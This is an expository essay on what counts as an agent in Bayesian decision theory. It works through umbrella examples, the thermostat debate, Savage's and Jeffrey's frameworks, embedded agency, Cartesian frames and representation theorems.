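# What Counts as an Agent in Bayesian Decision Theory

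## Decision theory, agents and the problem of defining one

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how beliefs, values and choices should fit together when the outcomes of choices are uncertain. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use it. It represents the value of an outcome as a number and the strength of a belief as a probability, which the chooser revises by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Its central rule is to prefer the act with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The agent is whatever has the beliefs and values and makes the choices.

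Decision theory sets exact conditions on a rational agent's attitudes but gives almost no account of what makes something an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent in a single parenthesis, as an entity, usually an individual person, capable of deliberation and action. That is enough for most purposes, but it doesn't settle whether a bee, a company or a heating control is an agent, because people who disagree about such cases usually also disagree about what deliberation and action are.

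### One choice in numbers

A person about to go for a walk wonders whether to take an umbrella. The encyclopedia gives this example without numbers, so the figures below are illustrative.

| | No rain (credence 0.7) | Rain (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable walk: 10 | miserable wet walk: 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable walk: 8 | comfortable walk: 8 |

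The columns are states of the world, which the walker does not control. The rows are acts. An act f leads to an outcome f(s) in each state s, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), with the sum running over all states s.

Walking without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Walking with it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8, so taking the umbrella is the better choice under the rule.

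The numbers p(s) are the walker's credences, or degrees of belief. They run from 0 (certainty that the state does not obtain) to 1 (certainty that it does), and across all the states they add up to 1. Another person facing the same weather can have different credences. A neighbour who has read a better forecast may have a credence in rain of only 0.1, in which case leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility for the neighbour, 9 against 8. The two acts have equal expected utility when the credence in rain is 0.2.

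The numbers u(f(s)) are utilities, and the choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between them as well as their order. If the utility of the comfortable walk drops from 8 to 6, the three outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6, against 7 for leaving it behind. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the gaps with gambles. If the walker finds a comfortable walk for certain exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the very comfortable walk and a 20 per cent chance of the miserable one, the comfortable walk sits four fifths of the way up the scale, at 8 out of 10. The ends of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 changes the original expected utilities from 7 and 8 to 29 and 33, and taking the umbrella is still the better choice. For the same reason, one person's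 8 and another person's 8 need not stand for equal satisfaction.

Preference is the comparison between options, but the theory's users disagree about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and think this judgement explains the choice. The "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. The difference affects even basic axioms such as completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare every pair of options. Completeness holds automatically if preference is just choice, since the agent will end up doing something, but it is doubtful if preference is judgement. A person may, for example, have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

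None of this requires the walker to do arithmetic. A separate encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, notes that rational choosers merely act as if they maximise expected utility and need not have the concept. This makes the theory more plausible as an account of people and easier to apply to things that are not people.

### Three uses of the theory

Someone facing a decision can use decision theory as advice, or to check whether a set of choices is consistent. Critics often object that real people violate its axioms. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that this is no problem for the theory, because it is a logic of consistent choice and provides a benchmark for people's choices rather than a description of them.

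A social scientist can use the same mathematics to explain what people do. *The End of Decision Theory* argues that this is the theory's real aim. On this view, the theory describes an idealised decider, which helps to explain actual behaviour much as idealisations do elsewhere in science. People would then have no general reason to imitate the ideal decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from them.

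An interpreter can also use the theory to infer attitudes from choices. If the interpreter knows the utilities in the table and sees the walker take the umbrella, they can infer that her credence in rain is at least 0.2.

It is not obvious that one theory can fill all these roles. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez also counts three, though he divides them a little differently, and he concludes that no supplemented version of decision theory can play any of them. A reviewer of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the discussion instructive but the conclusion less convincing.

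The uses of decision theory differ in how much they depend on what counts as an agent. Advice goes to someone who wants it, so the question of whether that person is an agent rarely comes up. Explanation and interpretation start with a moving body observed from outside, and someone has to decide whether to describe it in terms of credences and utilities at all. The best-known challenges to expected utility theory don't help with that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All four concern which preferences are rational, and both sides assume that there is a decision-maker who has them.

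### The standard conception of action, and a circle

The philosophy of action looks like the place to find the missing definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. What it calls the standard conception of action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and explains action in terms of intentional action. Suppose you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". On this conception, a being that could do nothing intentionally could not act, and so would not be an agent.

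Davidson's early view adds that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and that an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief. The walker wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep her dry. The causal version of this view, known as the standard theory, also requires that the attitudes cause the movement in the right way. Davidson gives an example in which they do not. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The climber has not acted, even though his belief and desire caused the movement they gave him reason to make.

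Many philosophers of action now agree with Michael Bratman that intentions have a distinct role in planning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. If they are right, a definition of agency based only on credence and utility is probably incomplete. But the desire-belief account remains common and fits decision theory most closely.

Using decision theory to define an agent can be circular. On the desire-belief view, an agent is a being that can act from beliefs and desires. One answer within decision theory is that preferences fix how strong a belief is. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the best-known version of the theory, defined comparative belief in terms of preference, so that to think heads more likely than tails is, roughly, to prefer a prize staked on heads to the same prize staked on tails. On the revealed-preference view, a preference is in turn a pattern of choice. But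 not every movement is a choice. If an umbrella's strap catches on a walker's coat and the umbrella comes along unnoticed, we learn nothing about her credence in rain. Taking the umbrella counts as a choice only if an agent did it, so the definition of an agent already depends on the idea of an agent.

The circularity is worse the more of its links are definitions. If choices are only evidence of preferences, there is no circle, because we are inferring unobservable preferences from observable choices. Philosophers who treat preference as judgement take this view. But a judgement is a mental attitude, so decision theory then presupposes a creature with a mind and cannot explain what such a creature is. Savage's link between belief and preferences among bets has a separate problem, because a person indifferent between all outcomes would have no preferences among bets but could presumably still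 think rain more likely than snow. Another response is to define belief, desire and choice jointly, by their relations to one another and to other things. Joint definition is not viciously circular in itself, but the relations to other things must be restrictive enough that the definition does not apply to nearly everything.

### Three questions

People who argue about agents often treat three questions as one: what an agent is, how an observer could recognise one, and where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

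People can recognise a thing without knowing what makes it that thing. Gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus, but for centuries assayers who knew nothing of protons identified it well enough by its streak on a stone. Philosophers disagree about whether being an agent is similarly distinct from being recognisable as one. Instrumentalists about mental states think it is appropriate to ascribe them when doing so yields successful predictions, so a good test for agency would leave nothing more to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think the ascription is right only if the system has the appropriate internal states with the appropriate content. For realists, successful predictions are evidence of those states but can be misleading. For instance, Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation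 by desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one by drives, which need no mental representation.

Computer science has tended to start from how to recognize an agent. *Agent Theories* (1994), a survey page on intelligent agents, begins with an entity that "appears to be the subject of beliefs, desires, etc." The word "appears" gives engineers something to build towards but leaves open what, if anything, would make it true that the entity has such states.

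The question of where an agent ends and its environment begins gets less attention, perhaps because skin gives people an obvious boundary. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues include the boundary in their definition of a minimal agent, which is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. They count bacteria as agents without crediting them with any representation of goals. In the umbrella table, someone has already drawn the boundary by deciding that the walker controls whether she takes the umbrella but not whether it rains. Her tendency to leave umbrellas on trains could be treated as part of her or as part of her environment.

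### When a theory may leave a notion undefined

A defender of decision theory can reply that every theory has primitives, notions it uses without defining. Modern axiomatic geometry, for example, leaves "point" undefined. Its axioms state how points and lines relate, and anything that stands in those relations counts as a point, including pairs of numbers, so all the theorems apply to the pairs too. This doesn't bother geometers, because people don't use geometry to find out which things in the world are really points.

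An equally liberal definition of "agent" has awkward results. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the lectern he is speaking from as a perfectly rational being that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. If staying has a utility of 1 and moving has a utility of 0, the lectern always maximises expected utility. Dennett disqualifies it because this description yields no predictions that people did not already have. That is a sensible reason, but it does not come from the axioms, which the lectern satisfies.

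Whether "agent" can be left undefined therefore depends on the question. Working out what follows from a given set of credences and utilities doesn't require a definition, but deciding whether the lectern has credences does, because the theory assumes from the start that it is being applied to something that has them. A similar problem arises in the philosophy of action, where volitionist theories hold that a movement is an action when an act of will causes it, and that acts of will are actions by their own nature. Most philosophers reject these theories, largely because they treat an agent's control as primitive when what it consists in seemed to need explaining.

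McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, offers a middle position. Scientific concepts get their meaning mostly from theories, and people accept a theory because it fits a large collection of phenomena. He suggests that mental concepts work the same way and can be no more precise than their theory. Two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell can settle the matter by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing. That seems right about skiing, but disputes over agency are harder to settle because the parties often do not share a theory.

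### The thermostat

The stock example of such a dispute is McCarthy's simple thermostat. When set to 20 degrees, it turns the heat on when the room falls to 19 and off when the room reaches 21, and in between it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

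McCarthy concedes that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and admits that he insists on it partly to provoke. He defends it on the grounds that the ascribed beliefs are consistent, arise from observation, and lead to action that serves the ascribed goal. They also stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. In a reply to the philosopher John Searle, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he adds that the vocabulary is practical, since a child can immediately understand that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compares simple believers to 0 and 1 in arithmetic. Nobody would invent numbers just to count sets that small, but a number system without them would be worse.

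Searle had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. Those who agree with him hold that the study of mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that implies otherwise is therefore false.

Dennett calls anything an intentional system if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. He accepts that a thermostat is one, but considers it as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Little in the device itself therefore makes its states about temperature.

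Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that this concedes too much. He proposes a "unity condition" under which we can legitimately attribute beliefs and wants only where doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that seeks food in many ways, on many different cues, can meet this condition, but a thermostat cannot if one kind of input always produces one kind of output and a sentence about temperature and a switch covers every case. McCarthy's point about different mechanisms concerns a unity across many devices, whereas Bennett requires unity within the behaviour of one. Bennett's requirement seems more relevant to whether this particular thermostat has beliefs.

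The four disagree about what a system must do, or have inside it, to count as an agent. Examining the thermostat would not settle this, because all four already know how it works.

The question of where to draw an agent's boundary arises here too. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs and a third that controlled the temperature of the central hot water. One day it was too hot upstairs, and he asked which of the devices had a false belief. None of them did; a valve had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. Each thermostat had worked correctly, but the heating system as a whole had failed at its goal and could not detect the failure.

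## Where the agent enters the formalism

Someone has to list the rows and columns of a decision table before any calculation starts. Before his first formula in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) describes agents as entities with the resources to represent, evaluate and change the world, and adds that a genuine decision problem needs actions that they can choose to perform or forgo. Versions of decision theory differ in how much of this they put into the mathematics.

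### Savage's acts

In Savage's theory, states are outside the agent's control, as in the umbrella table, and consequences are "anything that may happen to an agent". Both explanations mention an agent, but the mathematics contains only a set of states, a set of consequences and the set of acts, which are all the functions from states to consequences.

Suppose the walker distinguishes three kinds of weather: dry, rain, and a gale strong enough to turn an umbrella inside out. Suppose she also distinguishes three consequences: a very comfortable walk with her hands free, a comfortable walk with an umbrella to carry, and a miserable wet walk.

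| Act | Dry | Rain | Gale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable | miserable | miserable |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable | comfortable | miserable |
| Constant comfort | very comfortable | very comfortable | very comfortable |
| Upside-down walk | miserable | very comfortable | very comfortable |

Any of the three consequences can go with each of the three states, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acts. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it, but nobody can perform "constant comfort", which would keep her dry and empty-handed in a gale, or the "upside-down walk", which would soak her only when the weather is dry. In general, m consequences and n states give mⁿ acts, so ten of each give ten billion.

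Savage cannot simply cross out the impossible acts. He compares two consequences by comparing the constant acts that deliver them whatever the state. The bets through which he defines comparative belief are acts too. His axioms therefore require the agent to rank all 27 acts. That amounts to 351 pairwise comparisons, and the walker at her front door faces one of them. (How far a full ranking fixes her credences and utilities is a matter for the section on representation theorems.)

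People can have preferences about things they cannot do. Most walkers would say they prefer constant comfort to constant misery. But this defence works best if a preference is a judgement. An observer who identifies preferences with choices can learn almost none of the ranking by watching the walker, and it is hard to say what would count as a thermostat's preference between two acts it could not perform.

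Savage also requires that the act not affect which state obtains, and that a consequence be equally valuable in every state. Bradley uses health insurance to show how hard it is to meet both conditions. Someone who buys insurance may take less care of her health, so the purchase affects whether she falls ill. The same income may also be worth more or less to her when she is ill. She could try to fix the second problem by including her health in the consequence, as in "full income and good health". But then a constant act would have to deliver good health in a state of poor health, which is a contradiction. The first problem concerns agency more directly, because to list the states correctly one must already know what the agent can influence.

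### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of the theory drops the division between states, consequences and acts and treats them all as propositions, which the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". As Bradley explains, rain is a state of the world to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who performs rain dances, so Jeffrey leaves the distinction to context. He also objects to Savage's imaginary acts because they conflict with the agent's own beliefs about causes. For example, a commuter may think she can make it true that she arrives on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but she does not think she can make it true that she arrives late if traffic is light and on time if it is heavy.

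Jeffrey gives each proposition A a desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways in which A could be true:

Des(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · Des(A and Sᵢ), where the sum runs over a set of mutually exclusive states Sᵢ that cover every case.

P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in Sᵢ on the assumption that A is true. With the numbers from the original umbrella table, and weather that does not depend on umbrellas, "I take the umbrella" has a desirability of 8 and "I leave the umbrella" has a desirability of 7, as before. But the formula applies equally well to the weather. If the walker gives herself an even chance of taking the umbrella, rain or no rain, then

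Des(it rains) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4

Des(it does not rain) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

"It does not rain" is more desirable than either of the things she can do. Under a rule to make the most desirable proposition true, she would have to stop the rain. Hedden (2012) gives a starker example in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has enormous expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about.

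For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". That is sensible, but P and Des do not specify which propositions are within the agent's power. The walker might have a friend at home in bed who shares all her credences and cares about her comfort exactly as she does. The two could agree on the credence and desirability of every proposition, including "the walker takes the umbrella", but that proposition is an option only for the walker. So a complete statement of someone's credences and desirabilities can leave open which propositions, if any, they have the power to make true.

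### What makes something an option

The obvious remedy is to add a list of options and say what qualifies a proposition as an option. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, notes that we can ignore the problem as long as decision theory is an abstract study of ready-made decision problems, but not if the theory is meant to explain or guide actual choices, or to define what it is to be an agent with certain beliefs and desires.

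David Lewis proposed in 1981 that an agent's options are the most detailed propositions the agent can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, replies that these propositions would be too detailed. If Caesar crossed the Rubicon and I can raise my hand, then by raising it I make true the proposition that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. By the same reasoning, the most detailed proposition I can make true would include all of history, most of which I don't know.

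The surplus detail can distort how options are ranked. *Objects of Choice* gives an example in which you find a shrub and can't tell whether it bears blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. It in fact bears blueberries, so you can make it true that you eat a blueberry. Your credence in being poisoned, given that you eat a blueberry, is about zero. If "I eat a blueberry" were one of your options, it could therefore come out best even when you were nearly sure that the berries were tutsan.

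An agent's options must therefore depend on what she knows as well as what she can do. Jeffrey later required options to be propositions that the agent can be sure are true if she wishes them to be. John Pollock proposed evaluating conditional policies, roughly of the form "try this if you can", because any ordinary action can fail. Hedden requires that you be able to do whatever is an option for you, that you believe you can do it, and that your options depend only on your beliefs and desires. He concludes that your options are the decisions you can make at that moment. In a case from Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)*, Bob suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. He can turn on the light, but doing so can't be his option, because he ought to consider what else the button might control. On Hedden's view, deciding to press the button is his option whatever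 the button turns out to do.

But Hedden's conditions conflict with one another. The walker could have a device in her brain that would block a decision to leave the umbrella but stays idle because she is never inclined to make one. Her beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the device, but she cannot decide to leave the umbrella. If options depend only on beliefs and desires, then she lacks this option even when there is no device. The same argument applies to any decision, so nobody would ever have any options. The natural response is to let options depend partly on facts outside the agent's attitudes, so even a perfect description of her mind would not be enough to list her options.

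Schwarz defines "can" more carefully than most. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, whereas a hiker at a junction turns left or right according to her beliefs and desires. He calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. This definition requires no special freedom of the will and is compatible with determinism. But it explains "can" through decisions, and decisions through beliefs and desires, so it applies only to something we already take to have beliefs and desires.

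If we define "options" without psychology, almost anything with a moving part has them. Suppose a system has options whenever variations in its internal state would lead to different outputs. Then the thermostat has two options, heat on and heat off, and a river lock has options too. If we keep the psychology in, the thermostat has options only if McCarthy was right to ascribe beliefs and a goal to it, which was the original dispute. The same problem arises with "control" and "decide", which either presuppose an agent or apply to nearly everything, depending on how we read them.

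Schwarz argues that no ordinary description of acts, intentions or decisions meets all the demands on options. He proposes that a model of a rational agent should contain a special domain of "virtual" option propositions. These propositions don't describe anything, but each corresponds to a decision the agent can make. His solution deliberately treats options as primitive, a drawback he acknowledges.

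### Credences about one's own choice

The desirability of rain depended on the walker's credence that she would take her umbrella. Some philosophers think she can't have this credence while she is still deciding whether to take it. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a proper decision model should contain probabilities for other things given the agent's present acts, but none for the acts themselves.

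One argument for this view concerns bets. If a credence is the rate at which someone will bet, the walker should have a steady rate for "I leave the umbrella", but she doesn't. Suppose prices and prizes are in units of utility, with taking the umbrella worth 8 to her and leaving it worth 7. She accepts a bet that costs 18 and pays 20 if she leaves the umbrella, because leaving it then guarantees a net gain of 2, which raises the value of that option to 9. If the bet instead costs 4.5 and pays 5, the odds are the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth only 7.5, so she declines and takes it. Her answer depends on the size of the net gain rather than the odds, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought she was to leave the umbrella.

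A credence in one's own act also seems useless for choosing, since Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of each act on the assumption that the agent performs it. Such a credence may even be incompatible with choosing. Suppose the walker is certain that she will do whatever is best, and knows that taking the umbrella is best. She is then certain that she will take it, and Levi thinks that she can no longer regard leaving it as an option.

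Wlodek Rabinowicz found that neither the argument about betting nor the one about uselessness rules out self-prediction. The bets show that betting is a poor way to measure this kind of credence, but not that the agent lacks it. James Joyce replied to Levi that a free agent can predict her own acts because her beliefs about them respond to her own deliberation. The walker can be 90 per cent confident that she will take the umbrella, change her mind, and have her confidence change with it. Alan Hájek defends the stronger claim that deliberation welcomes prediction. A credence that doesn't help with the present choice can still be useful elsewhere. For example, the walker needs some idea of whether she will take the umbrella to judge how likely she is to come home wet.

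The replies about bets seem to me more convincing than the argument they answer, since few people now think that a credence is just a betting rate. Certainty about one's own act is a harder case. If the agent is sure she won't perform A, so that P(A) = 0, the usual definition of P(S | A) as P(S and A) divided by P(A) gives 0/0, and the desirability of A is undefined. A theorist can avoid this by taking conditional credences as basic, but must then say where they come from for such acts.

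The dispute bears on what an agent is, though the participants rarely stress this. If Levi and Spohn were right, a gap in someone's credences would be a formal sign of what is up to her. The walker would then differ from her friend in bed after all, because the friend can have a credence about the umbrella and the walker can't. The sign would be unreliable, since people also lack credences about things that have never occurred to them. On the view of Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek, there is no such gap, and the list of options has to come from outside the credences.

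### A learner's own past actions

Acts that the agent has already performed raise a different problem. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) criticizes the classical theory for requiring the whole policy to be chosen before the agent starts interacting. He wants to build systems that are still uncertain which policy suits their environment. He argues that such a system can use ordinary Bayesian updating to learn from its past inputs, but must take causal structure into account when learning from its own past outputs.

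A small example with invented numbers shows why. A newcomer thinks it equally likely that she has moved to a wet town, where it rains on 80 per cent of days, or to a dry one, where it rains on 20 per cent. People who know their town carry an umbrella on nine days out of ten in the wet town and one day out of ten in the dry one. If she sees a long-standing resident with an umbrella, her credence that the town is wet should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But suppose she tosses a coin to decide which habit to copy, and as a result carries an umbrella herself. She learns nothing about the town from her own umbrella. No rain falls that day.

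| How she treats her own umbrella | Credence in "wet town" at first | After taking the umbrella | After a day without rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| As an intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An intervention sets a variable independently of its usual causes, so its value is no longer evidence about them. If the newcomer treats her own act as evidence, she ends a dry day more confident that the town is wet than when the day began. She is then more likely to copy the wet-town habit the next day and count that as further confirmation.

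The right rule depends on how she came to act. If a half-remembered weather report had influenced her, her umbrella would be some evidence about the town. But in every version she needs to know which entries in the record are her own doing. A bare sequence of events, "umbrella, no rain, umbrella, rain", does not contain that information, and a designer has to add it by labelling some entries as actions. (Whether the idea of an intervention already presupposes an agent is a question for the section on boundaries.)

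### Agents inside the world they model

In most formal models the labels come from fixed channels. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never needs to think about himself because he isn't in it. The paper's formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives shorter programs more weight (2 to the power of minus the program's length), and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Each environment is a function from actions to observations and rewards. AIXI is not computable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

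Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is too small to hold an accurate model of everything, and she is made of the same stuff as her surroundings. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. The world may also contain something that behaves exactly as she does, such as a copy running the same program, in which case it is unclear whether she should think of herself as controlling one body or two.

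Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. An agent that calculates with conditional credences and knows that it will take the $10 gets 0/0 when it asks what would happen if it took the $5. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider this sentence:

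If I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0.

Suppose there were a proof of the sentence. The agent would find it, take the $5 and get 5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

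Demski and Garrabrant doubt that making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do solves the problem. An agent that always turns left except when a cosmic ray damages its circuits might conclude that turning right is disastrous, because it would turn right only if it were broken. Forcing the agent to act at random occasionally gives it better data but can still mislead it. For example, an applicant for a job as a guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but would not be hired if stealing were their policy.

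Demski and Garrabrant point out that people take the $10 without difficulty, so the puzzle shows a fault in the formal accounts, not that embedded agents can't choose. They also notice that the right answer is easy to see from outside, where we describe the problem first and then ask which agent would do well in it. But to try different agents in the same problem, we must already have divided the world into a place for the agent and everything else, and they say making that division is most of the task.

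Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make some progress in stating the difficulty precisely in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and percepts as one joint history, and aim to prove that the failures people usually allege do occur.

### Cartesian frames

If the cut between agent and world causes the trouble, one response is to make the cut itself an object of study. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of ways the agent can choose to be, E is a set of ways the environment can be, and the operation · takes one of each and gives a world in W. A frame is a decision table with whole worlds in its cells. With the umbrella, it looks like this:

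| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

Garrabrant's original post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, defines control using only the table. An agent can ensure a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no worlds with it. The agent controls the property if it can do both. In this example, the agent controls whether there is an umbrella but not whether it rains.

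If the agent can see the weather before choosing, the frame gains two rows, "umbrella only in rain" and "umbrella only in sun". Garrabrant uses such conditional options to define observation. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. He proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no agent can observe what it controls. If the walker could observe her own umbrella-carrying in this sense, she could choose to carry an umbrella exactly when she isn't carrying one, which is a contradiction. The theorem resembles Levi's thesis, but it concerns what an agent's choice can depend on and does not involve credences.

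The same worlds can support many frames, and the theory describes how they are related. A company can be the agent in one frame and its sales department the agent in another, where the other departments' choices are part of the environment. McCarthy's upstairs thermostat could likewise be an agent whose environment includes the house's two other controllers. Swapping the rows and columns of any frame also produces a frame. In the umbrella example, the weather then becomes the agent and controls whether it rains.

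That symmetry keeps the mathematics tidy, but it also means that the mathematics can't be used to identify the agents. The four umbrella worlds can be split into two equal pairs in three ways: by whether there is an umbrella, by whether it rains, and by whether the two match (an umbrella in rain, or no umbrella in sun). The agent can control any one of these divisions and the environment either of the other two, which gives six two-by-two frames containing each world exactly once. In two of them the agent controls the rain. All six satisfy the definition, and we prefer the one in which the walker is the agent because we already think of the walker, rather than the weather, as making choices.

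So the framework still assumes agency, but in a different place. In the original post, Garrabrant takes an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of available actions as his most fundamental building block. A frame has the advantage of not assuming that the agent persists over time or has fixed input and output channels, and it lets people who draw an agent's boundary differently compare their versions exactly. But someone must supply the set of possible worlds and say which differences between them count as choices. Only one of the four worlds will occur, so watching what happens doesn't by itself reveal the rows.

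Frames also contain no credences, and no utilities unless someone adds them. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probability as future work, so for now a frame can represent what an agent could do but not that it maximises expected utility. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview about his next framework, describes the framework's aim as modelling how decisions and predictions depend on each other without taking belief or agency as primitive.

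## What representation theorems assume and what they show

The models described so far either leave out credences or take them as given. Representation theorems seem to offer a way to derive credences and utilities from something more basic, namely preferences. According to such a theorem, if preferences obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities for which the preferred act always has the higher expected utility. This suggests defining an agent as anything whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

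The definition works only if we can identify preferences before we know what counts as an agent, and if some things fail the axioms. If the definition is also meant to explain belief and desire, the credences and utilities in the theorem must be the agent's actual ones.

### Savage's theorem

Savage takes the states, consequences and acts described earlier and adds a relation ≽ on the acts, where f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g. He needs six axioms when there are finitely many consequences.

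| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The relation ≽ ranks every pair of acts, and is transitive: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, their order does not depend on what those shared consequences are. |
| P3 | If the agent prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it when only the consequence in some event is at stake, unless she treats the event as impossible. |
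| P4 | Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6 | If she prefers f to g, the states divide into finitely many events so small that changing either act's consequence on any one of them leaves her preference as it was. |

The relation satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a suitable probability function p on sets of states and a non-constant utility function u on consequences such that

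f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(f yields c) · u(c) ≥ Σ p(g yields c) · u(c),

where the sums run over all consequences c. Only one p will do. The function u is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

P6 implies that there are infinitely many states, so the umbrella table is too small for the theorem. We can enlarge it by adding coin tosses to the weather, and use the tosses to measure credences. Suppose the walker does not care which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses carries a prize, and so treats them as equally likely. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on 307 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on 308 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses narrow the interval. Given her credences, her preferences among gambles fix her utilities, as described earlier for the comfortable walk.

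Other theorems start from different rankings. The one that Jeffrey's theory relies on is due to the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What comes out | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with stated probabilities | Utilities | Utilities, apart from zero and unit |
| Savage | All functions from states to consequences | Credences and utilities | Credences; utilities apart from zero and unit |
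| Bolker and Jeffrey | Propositions | Credences and desirabilities | In general, neither |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern require the least of the agent, but they take the probabilities as given and so can't explain credence. Bolker and Jeffrey don't need Savage's impossible acts, but their result is weaker. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.5 in rain, with desirability −1, and 0.5 in dry weather, with desirability 1. As long as no proposition has a desirability of −2 or below, her ranking of propositions fits equally well with credences of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in dry weather, and desirabilities of −2 and ⅔. Her preferences then don't even determine whether she thinks rain is less likely than dry weather. In this theory, credences are unique only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

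### Whose ranking it is

Mathematically, ≽ is a set of ordered pairs. Ordering books by height also produces a complete and transitive relation, but not a preference relation. Something outside the theorem has to make ≽ a preference relation, most obviously an agent who has the preferences.

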